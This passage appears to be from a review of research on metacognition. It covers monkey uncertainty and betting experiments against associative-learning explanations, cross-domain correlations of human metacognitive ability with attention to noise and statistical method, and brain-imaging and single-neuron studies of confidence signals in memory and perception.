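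The model's predictions differed from Murph's response rates by about 0.02 on average. A rival model, in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty, did slightly better, with an average error of 0.014. In the rival model, the monkey sets two boundaries and declines whenever its impression falls between them. Both models have two adjustable numbers. When Smith, Zakrzewski and Church fitted each model to the other's output, they found that widening the uncertain region in one had the same effect as strengthening the decline response in the other. They conclude that a good fit can't support either interpretation. This is a sound reply to anyone who infers from the fit that Murph's behaviour was associative, but it doesn't answer Crystal, who needs only the weaker claim that the curve could have arisen without metacognition.

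### What the model predicts about transfer

Whether learned cues predict transfer depends on what the animal learns about declining. The successful transfers count heavily against the idea that it learns to decline particular displays. In the alternative, which Crystal calls "stimulus-independent", the decline response is equally attractive whatever is on the screen. A monkey that has just learned a new first-order task will have a strong tendency to answer easy displays and a weak tendency to answer hard ones. If the decline response keeps its old strength in the new task, the monkey will decline the hard displays from the start.

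This second version therefore predicts most of Brown's successes. Crystal and Foote extended it to memory by assuming that memory traces weaken with time, so that the decline response is stronger after a long wait. The model also predicts success on the brightness task, where Brown's monkeys did poorly, but it can explain why they declined so often. Answers on a newly learned task might be weaker overall than answers practised over thousands of trials, so the decline response would more often be the stronger one.

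A model that only counts each object's rewards partly fits the results of Washburn and colleagues, whose monkeys declined less often once they could know the answer. When two unfamiliar objects appear, neither has earned a reward, so the monkey should decline. If it guesses correctly, the reward strengthens its tendency to choose that object, so it should accept the second trial. After a wrong guess, the correct object still has no rewards, so the model predicts that the monkey will decline again, even though an experienced monkey knows to switch to that object. Comparing second trials after right and wrong guesses would show whether the monkeys relied on reward alone.

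The model doesn't directly apply to Kornell and colleagues' betting experiment. Their monkeys had already answered when the two bets appeared, so the bets weren't competing with an answer. If learning explains those bets, the monkeys must have used some other cue that carries over from perception to memory, such as hesitation.

A constant decline response acts as a single threshold, so it can explain transfer only if response strengths are roughly comparable across tasks and weak answers in each task tend to be wrong. Response strength would then be close to a domain-general signal, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether the monkey monitors this strength or simply makes the strongest response.

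### Delayed feedback and mixed tasks

J. David Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tried to break the link between declining and reward in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*. They gave feedback only after a block of trials, so participants could not connect a reward or timeout with the display that had caused it. Humans and one of two monkeys still declined appropriately. This shows that a monkey can do so without immediate feedback, but the other monkey's failure leaves open how many can.

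A monkey trained on one kind of display might still have learned a strategy specific to it. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2010) randomly mixed four first-order tasks, so the task could change from trial to trial. Four of five macaques used the decline response adaptively. A monkey relying on specific displays would have had to remember four sets of displays and constantly switch between them. This makes a general signal more plausible, but mixing tasks does not by itself show that a monkey can transfer the response to a task where it has never used it.

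Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) combined the two approaches in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*. Humans and monkeys did a series of quite different tasks, and received rewards and timeouts late and in a different order from the trials. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. The researchers interpret this as a decision based on cognitive monitoring, which they say need not involve full self-awareness.

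Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce the main findings. Only the hardest trials had come exclusively with delayed feedback. The monkeys could have learned strong responses to easier displays and applied them, more weakly, to displays nearer the boundary. They would then decline the hard trials because neither response was strong there, without having learned that those displays led to timeouts. Crystal makes the same point about the 2006 experiment.

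Delayed feedback therefore makes it unlikely that monkeys learn to fear particular hard displays during the test. It does much less to rule out the constant-attraction model, which doesn't assume such learning. A better test of that model would separate the strength of an answer from its accuracy, for instance with displays that strongly suggest the wrong answer. The model predicts that monkeys will confidently choose the wrong answer on these displays. But a monkey that judges its accuracy by how strongly an answer comes to mind should make the same errors, and people make errors of this kind too.

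### Hesitation and competition between responses

Response time could still have guided monkeys' bets in more than one task. In one experiment, two monkeys moved their eyes to a briefly flashed target and then bet on whether they had chosen correctly. In a trial-by-trial analysis, neither visual cues nor reaction times explained their bets. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, found that features of pictures predicted monkeys' bets on a memory test even after controlling for response time. Response time is therefore unlikely to explain all of the monkeys' betting, but these results don't show whether Kornell and colleagues' two monkeys used it on their first day with the memory test.

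Wavering between options is harder to classify because, as *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out, an animal can also feel its own movements. In people, wavering contributes to reports of confidence and difficulty. A monkey that based its bets on its own wavering would therefore be doing something people also do, but it would not need direct access to its memory.

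Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) made the broadest attempt to separate these possibilities, in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*. Their monkeys could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. Six of the seven hypotheses did without any monitoring of memory:

- The monkeys used their own hesitation or similar behaviour as a cue.
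- They had learned a fixed routine by rote.
- They reacted to a violated expectation.
- Competing responses decided the matter.
- They searched whenever they had nothing better to do, as a general strategy.
- They kept track of the answer through their posture.

The researchers found no evidence for any of these. They repeatedly found that monkeys chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether the experimenters had weakened it or it had varied naturally. They also found limited evidence that the monkeys responded to how easily a memory came to mind.

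If memory varies naturally between trials that look the same from outside, the monkeys' choices can't be explained by the length of the delay, which is a possible cue in Brown's memory tests. But this experiment tested only one kind of memory task, and it doesn't show that the monkeys in the transfer experiments used memory strength.

Response competition is easier to rule out through experimental design, and both the separate betting screens and Brown's final memory test did so. An associative model can still explain such results by assuming that a strong memory attracts the monkey to "take the test" and a weak one does not. A monkey in that model uses memory strength to predict success, which is very close to what Basile and colleagues mean by monitoring memory.

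### The value of declining, and why capuchins rarely do it

In Brown's experiments, declining a trial earned a pellet, which might make declining attractive in itself. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church point out that monkeys also decline adaptively when doing so earns nothing. When Murph declined, the only result was the next trial. But declining a hard trial still avoids a possible timeout and brings the next chance of food sooner, so removing the pellet makes declining less valuable but not worthless.

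Capuchin monkeys offer another test of this explanation, because they can learn these tasks but seldom decline. In one experiment, six capuchins judged whether displays were sparse or dense. In one version they could decline difficult displays near the middle of the range, and in another they earned rewards for classifying the same displays as "middle". They learned to use the middle response but essentially ignored the decline response. When the experimenters matched the pace and rewards of the two versions more closely, five of the six did the same, and the sixth also declined appropriately.

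If declining were just a third category for displays of medium density, capuchins should have learned it. Their failure suggests that declining requires something else, at least in some animals. In *Not Knowing What One Knows*, Smith, Smith and Beran (2018) contrast the capuchins' fairly consistent failures with the successes of great apes and some Old World monkeys, the group that includes macaques.

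But a capuchin may know that it is unsure and still prefer to guess. Beran and Friedlein describe earlier experiments in which capuchins were very reluctant to decline until their chance of guessing correctly was so low that declining was clearly worthwhile. Whether they decline thus depends partly on risk. Crystal also warns against treating a species' failure as proof that it lacks an ability, since a new method may reverse the result.

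### Bets that ignored the difficulty of the test

Beran and Friedlein's later tests show that macaques can ignore difficulty as well. After their monkeys showed little sensitivity in the first round of betting, they tried to make some memory tests obviously harder by mixing colourful clip-art pictures with red, pointed shapes that looked much alike. Accuracy was 76 percent on the clip art and 28 percent on the shapes, where guessing would give 25 percent. Yet of the 15 monkeys still in the experiment, twelve bet high and two bet low on at least 90 percent of trials. Only a capuchin named Nala mixed her bets, and her choices depended mostly on whether she had to bet before or after a ten-second delay.

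The stakes still penalized this mistake only lightly. For a monkey that would give up one pellet to avoid the extra 20 seconds of timeout, betting low at 28 percent accuracy would have been better by the equivalent of only about 0.15 pellets a trial. The difference would be larger for a monkey that valued its time more, and the researchers note that timeouts of this length usually teach monkeys effectively. They think it more likely that placing a bet while trying to remember a picture overloaded the animals. Hampton (2019) similarly describes metacognition in monkeys as sometimes effortful, because a competing mental task impairs it.

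One macaque in the group, Murph, was apparently the same animal whose selective declining the two models had fitted well. He bet high on at least 93 percent of trials in every condition of the last two tests. An animal that uses one confidence response well may fail to use another, so failure with bets is weak evidence that an animal cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong.

### When monkeys and people make the same mistake

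Good bets in the experiments above are hard to interpret because both metacognition and reward learning would tend to produce them. Bad bets can sometimes be more informative. People predict that they will remember words in large type better than words in small type, but their recall is no better. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys*, tested macaques for a similar error. The monkeys saw a line drawing and then had to pick it out from a set of four. In some sessions they bet before the test and in others after it. As in earlier work, they bet high more often on trials they got right.

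The researchers then drew half the pictures in black and half in light grey, all on white. Monkeys made more high bets on the black drawings, although they remembered both kinds equally well. The effect was small, but it remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Contrast was unrelated to the monkeys' chance of success, so they lost rewards by letting it influence their bets.

Ferrigno and colleagues treat this as evidence against associative learning, because reward should not teach an animal to use a cue that makes it worse off. This argument is persuasive against learning within the experiment but less persuasive against learning in general, since a monkey may have learned throughout its life that clear things are easier to recognise, and could apply this to a task where it doesn't hold.

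Monkeys and people make the same error, so both may judge their memories by how easily they process a picture or word. Psychologists count such judgments as metacognition when people make them. The error also shows that the judgment relied at least partly on a rule of thumb rather than on the state of the memory itself. A monkey can still use its bet to express how likely it is to remember something, even if it bases that estimate on a poor cue.

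It is unclear whether that cue was private, because the experiment changed both the darkness of the drawings and how easy they were to process. The monkeys may have sensed that dark drawings were easier to process, which only they could know, or they may have responded to the darkness, which anyone could see.

Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon also found that, among right answers, monkeys bet high more often when a picture was complex or unlike the others in the set, and less often when the wrong options resembled it. These features also predicted accuracy, so the monkeys may have been responding partly to memory strength. Limiting the analysis to right answers doesn't completely rule this out, because a monkey can choose one picture from a strong memory and another by a lucky guess. Contrast is clearer evidence that a picture's features affected the bets, because it left accuracy unchanged.

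Monkeys could also use ease of processing to place bets in both the old task and the new one. A clear line and a clearly remembered picture might both feel easy, and under ordinary conditions both would tend to produce right answers. Researchers could test this by varying the contrast in a monkey's first session with a new task. If its bets followed contrast there as well, at least part of what it had transferred would be a fallible rule about ease.

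### Explanations the controls leave open

Learned avoidance of particular displays now explains the monkeys' transfer poorly. It would have to account for results with new stimuli, a change from perception to memory, four tasks in random order, and feedback that came too late to show which display had led to it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain such behaviour. Crystal replies that a consensus doesn't settle the matter, and the constant-attraction model supports that reply because most of these controls don't rule the model out.

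Smith, Zakrzewski and Church object that critics keep replacing one associative cue with another, from aversion to response time to wavering. They argue that a single state of uncertainty would explain the results on perception, memory and other tasks at least as simply. Their argument would be stronger if the same monkeys had passed all the controls, but different monkeys faced different ones. Couchman and colleagues' monkeys had delayed feedback, Brown's monkeys had to choose before a memory test, and Basile and colleagues' monkeys responded to natural lapses in memory. Monkeys could therefore have used hesitation in one experiment and the length of the delay in another.

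An experiment could combine these controls. Monkeys that had used the decline response only in perceptual tasks would be offered it for the first time in a memory task. They would choose whether to take each test before seeing it, always wait the same length of time, and receive feedback only at the end of the session. If they were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on compulsory ones, neither the delay, nor hesitation over the options, nor learning during the session could explain the difference. An associative explanation would then have to assume that the strength of the memory itself guides the choice.

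## Correlations in metacognitive ability across tasks in people

The monkey experiments involved too few animals to show whether an individual that monitors its perception well also monitors its memory well. With people, researchers can correlate metacognitive sensitivity scores across tasks in hundreds of participants.

One early result came from two visual tasks, judging a pattern's contrast and judging its orientation. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, a review, reports that metacognitive accuracy, or how well people could tell when they were right, correlated at 0.71 across the two tasks, while performance correlated at only 0.05.

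General attention or motivation would not easily explain this correlation, since either should also have made performance correlate. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, argue similarly and add that the M-ratio in perceptual tasks was unrelated to fluid intelligence among about 1,000 people. Age is another possible common cause, but *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* found that the M-ratio changed little across six age groups, for memory or for perception. Careless confidence ratings are harder to exclude. Someone who works hard at the tasks but rates their confidence without much thought would have lower sensitivity on every task, while their accuracy would be unaffected.

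Even without such a cause, a correlation would not establish a common signal. Two separate monitoring systems could produce correlated scores if stress or fatigue impaired both. Rouault and colleagues describe a study in which the scores correlated, apparently because two brain regions, each linked to one task, tended to be large in the same people. Conversely, people who have a common signal could show almost no correlation if some lose information about their memories before it reaches that signal and others lose information about what they see.

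### Perception and memory

Rouault and colleagues pooled 19 experiments that measured sensitivity with AUROC or the M-ratio. Nine compared perceptual tasks with one another, including vision, hearing and touch, and ten compared perception with memory.

| Comparison | Experiments | Pooled correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception with perception | 9 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
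| Perception with memory | 10 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| All | 19 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

People who monitor one kind of perception well therefore tend to monitor others well, but these experiments provide little evidence that they also monitor their memory well. Even within perception, one experiment found that people's scores for judging their heartbeat and their breathing correlated with each other but not with their scores for touch. Some of the perceptual correlations may be too high, because not every experiment that used AUROC matched the difficulty of its tasks.

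Task format may have lowered the correlation with memory. In many memory experiments, people see one word and say whether it was on an earlier list, whereas in perceptual experiments they often choose between two stimuli. Confidence is much less informative after a "no" than after an equivalent "yes", so a yes-or-no memory test may give a different score from a two-choice test even if the person's self-knowledge is the same. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study of 100 people that used two-choice tasks in both domains, with 120 trials, and found a correlation of 0.31. But other experiments with closely matched tasks found no correlation, so format can't be the whole explanation.

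### How noisy scores weaken a correlation

Noise in the scores also hides correlations. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people. If the errors on two tasks are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and each score has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will average 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. Psychologists call this reduction attenuation.

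Attenuation makes correlations much harder to detect in small studies. A study needs about 20 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 134 for a correlation of 0.24. Mazancieux and colleagues note that earlier studies of this question had between 23 and 52 participants. Studies of that size have about a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, so most would report no significant correlation even though the true one is strong.

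A reliability of 0.4 is close to what Rahnev found for the M-ratio across days, with 400 trials a day. With 50 trials, reliability was only 0.16, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.10, almost exactly the pooled correlation between perception and memory. Rahnev suggests that low reliability may explain past failures to find correlations across domains. But noise should also have weakened the correlations between perceptual tasks. Even if the true correlation between those tasks were perfect, scores would need a reliability of about 0.55 to produce the observed correlation of 0.55. Noise can therefore explain the gap between the two pooled correlations only if the memory experiments were much noisier than the perceptual ones.

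Day-to-day reliability may also be the wrong figure to use, because people often do both tasks in one session. A bad day then lowers both scores, which tends to raise the correlation. Rahnev's comparison of odd and even trials is more relevant to such studies. Reliability averaged 0.42 across 17 measures with 50 trials, and was at least 0.83 for every measure with 100. A study with 40 or 50 trials per task would still underestimate a true correlation by more than half, but one with 100 or more might underestimate it only a little. Day-to-day reliability matters if the researcher wants to show that metacognitive ability is a lasting trait. For studies of individual differences, Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person.

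### Four tasks in 181 people

Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four varied tasks, with only 40 trials in each. In the episodic memory task, participants studied pairs of words and later chose which of two words had been paired with a cue. In the semantic memory task, they answered general-knowledge questions, such as which is the largest department in France. In the perceptual task, they chose which of two circles contained more dots. In the executive task, they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second and picked the answer that gave the sum of the numbers followed by the letters, here 14AN. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

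The researchers estimated the correlation in M-ratio between tasks in two ways. The simple method estimates the M-ratio separately for each person and task, then correlates the estimates. The hierarchical method fits everyone's data together. It assumes that people's true M-ratios follow a population distribution and estimates the correlation between tasks as part of that distribution. People whose ratings give only an imprecise estimate therefore have less influence, and the result is a range of plausible correlations that accounts for noise in the individual estimates.

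| Pair of tasks | M-ratio, hierarchical (95 percent interval) | M-ratio, simple | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory and perception | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Episodic and semantic memory | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Episodic memory and executive | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Perception and semantic memory | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
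| Perception and executive | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Semantic memory and executive | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Only two of the six M-ratio correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests with the simple method, while five of the six intervals excluded zero with the hierarchical method. In the researchers' simulations, the hierarchical estimates were closer to the true correlations when each task had 40 trials, but the two methods no longer differed in accuracy at 400. This supports the higher hierarchical estimates, but their intervals are so wide that perception and semantic memory might share a modest part of their metacognitive ability or nearly all of it. Mazancieux and colleagues also adopted the hierarchical model after collecting the data, so the result needed a preregistered test.

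Metacognitive ability correlated at 0.41 between the two memory tasks and at 0.69 between counting dots and answering general-knowledge questions, although people who did well on one of the latter two tasks did not tend to do well on the other. This is not the pattern one would expect if memory and perception had separate monitoring systems. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people can often see how hard each question is in the dot and general-knowledge tasks. A large difference in the number of dots looks easy to judge, and most people would agree that a question about a very famous actor is easier than one about an obscure actor. People agree less about which pairs of unrelated words are hard to remember.

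If so, the shared ability may be the ability to recognise what most people find difficult. This skill would be general but rely on a public cue, so even a very high correlation between tasks would not show that people consult a private signal. Rahnev points out that mixing easy and hard trials also inflates M-ratios, and the difference in the dots task ranged from 1 to 25. Performance on that task was also low, with an average d′ of 0.92. Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1 because the M-ratio becomes unstable when d′, its denominator, is small.

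### Larger and broader studies

Lund and colleagues ran a preregistered test with two quizzes, one about nutrition and the other about the global economy, and adapted the questions to match performance on them. Participants also did tests of episodic memory and visual perception. The M-ratio correlated across domains even when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. The domains shared up to 15 to 20 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 to 0.45, well above the 0.09 in the meta-analysis of perception and memory.

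Surprisingly, the two quizzes had the lowest correlation. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may have different prior beliefs about how much they know in each field. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, a study of 330 people across memory, vision and similar quizzes, supports the idea that such beliefs change separately in each domain. But someone who thinks they know a lot about food would probably give higher confidence ratings to both right and wrong answers. Prior beliefs could explain the low correlation in sensitivity only if they were more specific, such as believing that one knows about vitamins but not about calories.

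*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* examined how ten tasks group together, using data from three studies in Denmark and Poland with between 253 and 547 adults. It used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers propose that certain tasks depend on the same underlying ability and check how well this grouping reproduces the observed correlations. The results supported a weak general ability, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. This agrees with the stronger correlations within perception that Rouault and colleagues found. Mazancieux and colleagues had only one perceptual task, so they could not have detected a perceptual module.

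*Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Plate, Govil and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to choices with no right answer. Online, 128 people chose between a small sum now and a larger one later, and between a sure sum and a lottery. After each choice, they rated how confident they were that it reflected their true preference. Since no choice could be wrong, the researchers measured how well confidence followed the reliability of the choice, meaning how likely the person was to choose the same option again. Their measure, meta-uncertainty, is the amount of noise in a person's estimate of their own uncertainty.

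Meta-uncertainty correlated at 0.58 between the two kinds of choice. It correlated at 0.84 between two versions of a task about the tilt of a pattern, but the versions differed only in how much the contrast varied, so this comparison is closer to testing the same task twice. All four correlations between choosing and perceiving were positive, but only one had substantial statistical support. People also reported confidence differently in the two domains. In the preference tasks, they rated it on a four-point scale after choosing. In the perceptual task, they gave their answer and a high or low confidence report with a single button press, and their pay depended on both. This difference in reporting could explain the weak correlations as easily as the difference in domain.

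Plate and colleagues also simulated people with known correlations between tasks. When they fitted the two tasks separately and then correlated the results, they estimated the strongest correlations at less than half their true size. Fitting both tasks together largely removed this error. The study on the ten Danish and Polish tasks also found higher correlations with hierarchical estimation, so part of the disagreement in this literature comes from the choice of statistical method.

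Similar tasks continue to give the clearest results. In *Evidence for a Domain-General Metacognitive Ability for Visual Working Memory*, Altayar and Fukuda (2026) report a metacognitive ability common to visual working memory and visual long-term memory. They call it domain-general, but both tasks test memory for things people have seen, and many other researchers would put them in the same domain.

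### Average confidence

Average confidence usually correlates across tasks more strongly than metacognitive sensitivity does. Rouault and colleagues describe an experiment with four perceptual tasks in which average confidence correlated strongly across several of them, while AUROC correlated for only one pair of tasks. Individuals also repeated their own characteristic patterns of ratings from task to task.

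These habits are related to mental health. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, people compared numbers of dots in one task and the populations of countries in the other. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in both tasks but no less accurate. Those with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident in both but less accurate. None of these symptoms was related to the M-ratio.

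In that study, the general level of confidence correlated at 0.52 across tasks and the M-ratio at 0.09. How much of this gap is due to noise depends on the reliability one assumes. Based on Rahnev's day-to-day figures, with about 140 trials per task the reliability would be roughly 0.86 for average confidence and 0.25 for the M-ratio, which would imply true correlations of about 0.60 and 0.36. If the within-session reliability was 0.8, however, the M-ratio's true correlation would be only about 0.11. Correcting for noise also magnifies the sampling error. The observed 0.09 is compatible with anything from about zero to 0.18, so correcting it with a reliability of 0.25 gives a range from about zero to 0.7.

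Mazancieux and colleagues got opposite results from two methods. For all six pairs of tasks, average confidence correlated more strongly between the two tasks than the M-ratio did when they used the simple method, and less strongly when they used the hierarchical one.

People's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings may also contribute to the correlations in the M-ratio. When Rahnev recoded ratings towards higher confidence, M-ratios rose with an average effect size of 0.27, which was smaller than the effect on AUROCs. Someone who gives high ratings on every task could therefore get slightly higher M-ratios on all of them without being any better at recognising errors. Researchers could test for this by controlling for average confidence on both tasks when they correlate the M-ratios.

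## Confidence signals in the brain during memory and perception

Brain recordings can show more directly than correlations between scores whether people register confidence in the same way during two tasks. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. They trained a classifier to tell high confidence from low confidence in a perceptual task and tested it in a memory task, then did the same in the other direction.

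### Matching a memory task to a perceptual one

Thirty healthy adults took part. The researchers excluded two who missed too many trials and four who moved too much in the scanner, which left 24. In the perceptual task, participants saw two items and picked the brighter one. In the memory task, they studied nine items in a row and then picked the studied item from a pair on each of nine trials. Both tasks used words in half of the blocks and abstract line drawings in the other half, so they did not differ in the type of material.

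In half of the blocks, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer. In the other half, the computer highlighted a number after each answer and participants pressed the matching button. The highlighted numbers were their own ratings from an earlier block, in a new order. These blocks used the same screen and finger movements but required no judgment of confidence.

Morales and colleagues adjusted the difference in brightness to bring accuracy to 77 percent in perception and 78 percent in memory. Average confidence was also similar, at 2.62 and 2.47. Accuracy differed more within each type of material. It was 73 percent in perception and 67 percent in memory for shapes, and 81 and 89 percent for words. Participants took almost twice as long to answer in the memory task, at 1.22 seconds compared with 0.64. Metacognitive ability did not correlate across the two tasks, as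 in many behavioural studies of this size.

### Testing the classifier on the other task

Each participant completed three scanning runs per task. For each run, the researchers used activity between the answer and the confidence rating to estimate one pattern for low ratings (1 or 2) and another for high ratings (3 or 4). They trained a linear classifier to tell low from high confidence using the six patterns from one task, then tested it on the six from the other. For comparison, they also trained it on two runs of a task and tested it on the third. Chance accuracy was 50 percent in both tests.

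The researchers chose four regions in advance from earlier studies. Two were on the midline between the hemispheres. One of these was in the medial frontal cortex (the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area), and the other was the precuneus, towards the back of the brain. The remaining two were in the left and right anterior prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. The table gives the p value for the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50 percent. Because they tested four regions, the researchers required p to be below .0125.

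| Region | Tested on the other task | Tested on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal cortex | .010 | .025 |
| Precuneus | .0001 | .17 |
| Left anterior prefrontal cortex | .19 | .32 |
| Right anterior prefrontal cortex | .34 | .001 |

In the two midline regions, a classifier trained on one task could decode confidence in the other. In the right anterior prefrontal cortex, decoding worked only when the classifier was trained and tested on the same task. Its average accuracy was then 62 percent (59 percent for perception and 64 percent for memory), or about 7.4 of each person's 12 patterns, compared with six by guessing. This accuracy was significantly higher than the accuracy across tasks (p = .03). Morales and colleagues conclude that the brain has both a generic confidence signal and signals specific to each task. They suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may "tag" confidence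 with information about the current task, which would help a person decide which of several tasks or strategies to trust.

In the precuneus, decoding worked across tasks but not significantly within them. This is odd, because if high confidence produces the same pattern in memory as in perception, it should also produce the same pattern in two runs of the memory task. One likely reason is that the within-task classifier was trained on only four patterns and the cross-task classifier on six, so a non-significant result in this experiment may reflect a shortage of data. That explanation works less well for the right anterior prefrontal cortex, where the cross-task classifier did worse than the within-task one despite having more training data.

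The buttons could also have produced false transfer. In both tasks, participants gave low ratings with the index and middle fingers and high ratings with the ring and little fingers, so a classifier trained on one task could have succeeded on the other by detecting which fingers moved. Morales and colleagues used the blocks with highlighted numbers to find areas whose activity distinguished the buttons, then excluded those areas from a whole-brain search. They could still decode confidence across tasks from activity in the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus, as well as in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, two regions that also respond to reward.

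The researchers then asked whether patterns linked to confidence could predict accuracy when participants were not asked for a rating. They trained a classifier on high and low confidence and tested it on right and wrong answers in the blocks with highlighted numbers, and also did the reverse. This worked in the medial frontal cortex (p = .03) and the right anterior prefrontal cortex (p = .02), without correction for multiple tests, but not in the precuneus. The precuneus had the clearest cross-task signal of confidence but no detectable signal of accuracy. It may still monitor accuracy, because this test would miss a signal that arises only after a person answers. The accuracy patterns came from the period before the answer, and the confidence patterns came from the period after it.

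### What a shared pattern might track

People tend to feel less sure on hard trials, which also take longer, require more effort and may be more arousing. If medial frontal activity rises with effort in any task, a classifier trained on confidence will transfer even if that activity plays no part in the judgment. Matching the average accuracy of the two tasks doesn't solve this problem, because difficulty still varies across trials within each task. Participants also did better on words than on shapes in both tasks, so if they gave words higher ratings, the classifier could have succeeded partly by telling words from shapes. Morales and colleagues note that the signals in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex might reflect the expected value of being right.

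Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined 47 imaging studies, with a total of 2,215 participants, and looked for brain regions where activity peaks from different studies clustered more than expected by chance. Studies of decisions, mostly perceptual ones, and studies of memory both produced clusters in the medial frontal cortex and the right insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. Only the memory studies produced clusters in the parahippocampal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, and only the decision studies produced one in the right anterior prefrontal cortex.

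Vaccaro and Fleming caution that regions appearing to track confidence may instead track response time or difficulty. Most of the studies also tested only one domain, so differences between memory and decisions could come from differences in materials. The method also did not account for the direction of each effect, so a region where activity rose with confidence in memory but fell with confidence in perception would still count as shared.

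Rouault, Lebreton and Pessiglione (2023), in *A shared brain system forming confidence judgment across cognitive domains*, used the same written statements in both tasks to remove the difference in materials. In one task, participants judged whether a statement was true, and in the other, whether it had stayed on the screen for a long or short time. In both tasks, confidence correlated positively with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and negatively with activity in a network of prefrontal and parietal areas. But difficulty and response time also predicted confidence in both tasks, so the shared activity could partly reflect those factors.

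Researchers can include response time in their statistical model, as *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* does for a single task. This reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of response time for an effect of confidence. But if people feel unsure partly because they notice that they answered slowly, controlling for response time also removes some of the confidence signal.

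It is better to use two tasks whose errors differ in speed. Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025) did this in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and is much faster than fMRI. Their 21 participants first judged, under time pressure and with no mention of confidence, which of two fields contained more dots. They then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, and rated their confidence.

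The researchers trained a classifier to separate errors from right answers in the dot task, using brain activity from 250 to 350 milliseconds after each answer. The same classifier also separated errors from right answers in the tone task, using activity about half a second after the answer. Errors were slightly faster than right answers in the dot task (0.43 seconds compared with 0.46) but much slower in the tone task (1.27 compared with 0.99). The classifier tended to label right answers about the tones as right, whereas one that had only learned to detect fast answers would have tended to label them as errors. This is good evidence that the shared signal doesn't simply reflect response time. Participants didn't rate their confidence in the dot task, which suggests that the signal arises even when nobody asks for a confidence judgment.

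The classifier's output also tracked confidence in the tone task on trials where people thought they were probably right. This relationship disappeared when the researchers included only correct answers, even though this removed only a tenth of the trials. The signal may therefore reflect errors that people partly noticed more than degrees of confidence in correct answers.

Both of these tasks were perceptual, and behavioural correlations are also strongest between perceptual tasks. *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* also tested only perception. It found single neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex that encoded confidence in decisions about both smells and sounds. Their activity also predicted how long a rat would wait for a reward and how it changed its strategy on later trials, so the signal could plausibly guide behaviour. Neither experiment shows that the signal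 extends to memory.

### What a failed decoder might mean

Failure to decode confidence across tasks is hard to interpret for other reasons. Each fMRI measurement in the experiment by Morales and colleagues averaged activity over a cube about three millimetres on a side, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researchers also smoothed the images before testing the four regions. Neurons that respond to confidence in both tasks could be mixed with neurons that respond in only one, and a classifier using these averages might miss them. Slow changes in the signal between runs could also make two patterns look different when the underlying activity is the same.

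Recordings from single neurons avoid this averaging. *Human medial temporal lobe (MTL) and medial frontal cortex (MFC) neurons represent metacognitive confidence* (Layher, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster, reports preliminary results from 334 neurons in five patients with electrodes implanted in their brains because of epilepsy. In one task, the patients decided whether they had seen a picture before. In the other, they decided whether an image contained more red or blue dots. The firing rates of 61 neurons differed between high and low confidence, but 57 of these neurons showed the difference in only one task.

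The test was lenient, because it counted a neuron if either task gave a p value below .05. With 334 neurons and two tests each, about 33 would pass by chance even if none responded to confidence, and nearly all of those would pass in only one task. Up to about half of the 61 could therefore be false positives. Four neurons passed in both tasks, which is close to the three or so expected if responses in the two tasks were unrelated. The data therefore show no sign of a general signal in single neurons, but they are only weak evidence that the neurons are specialised.

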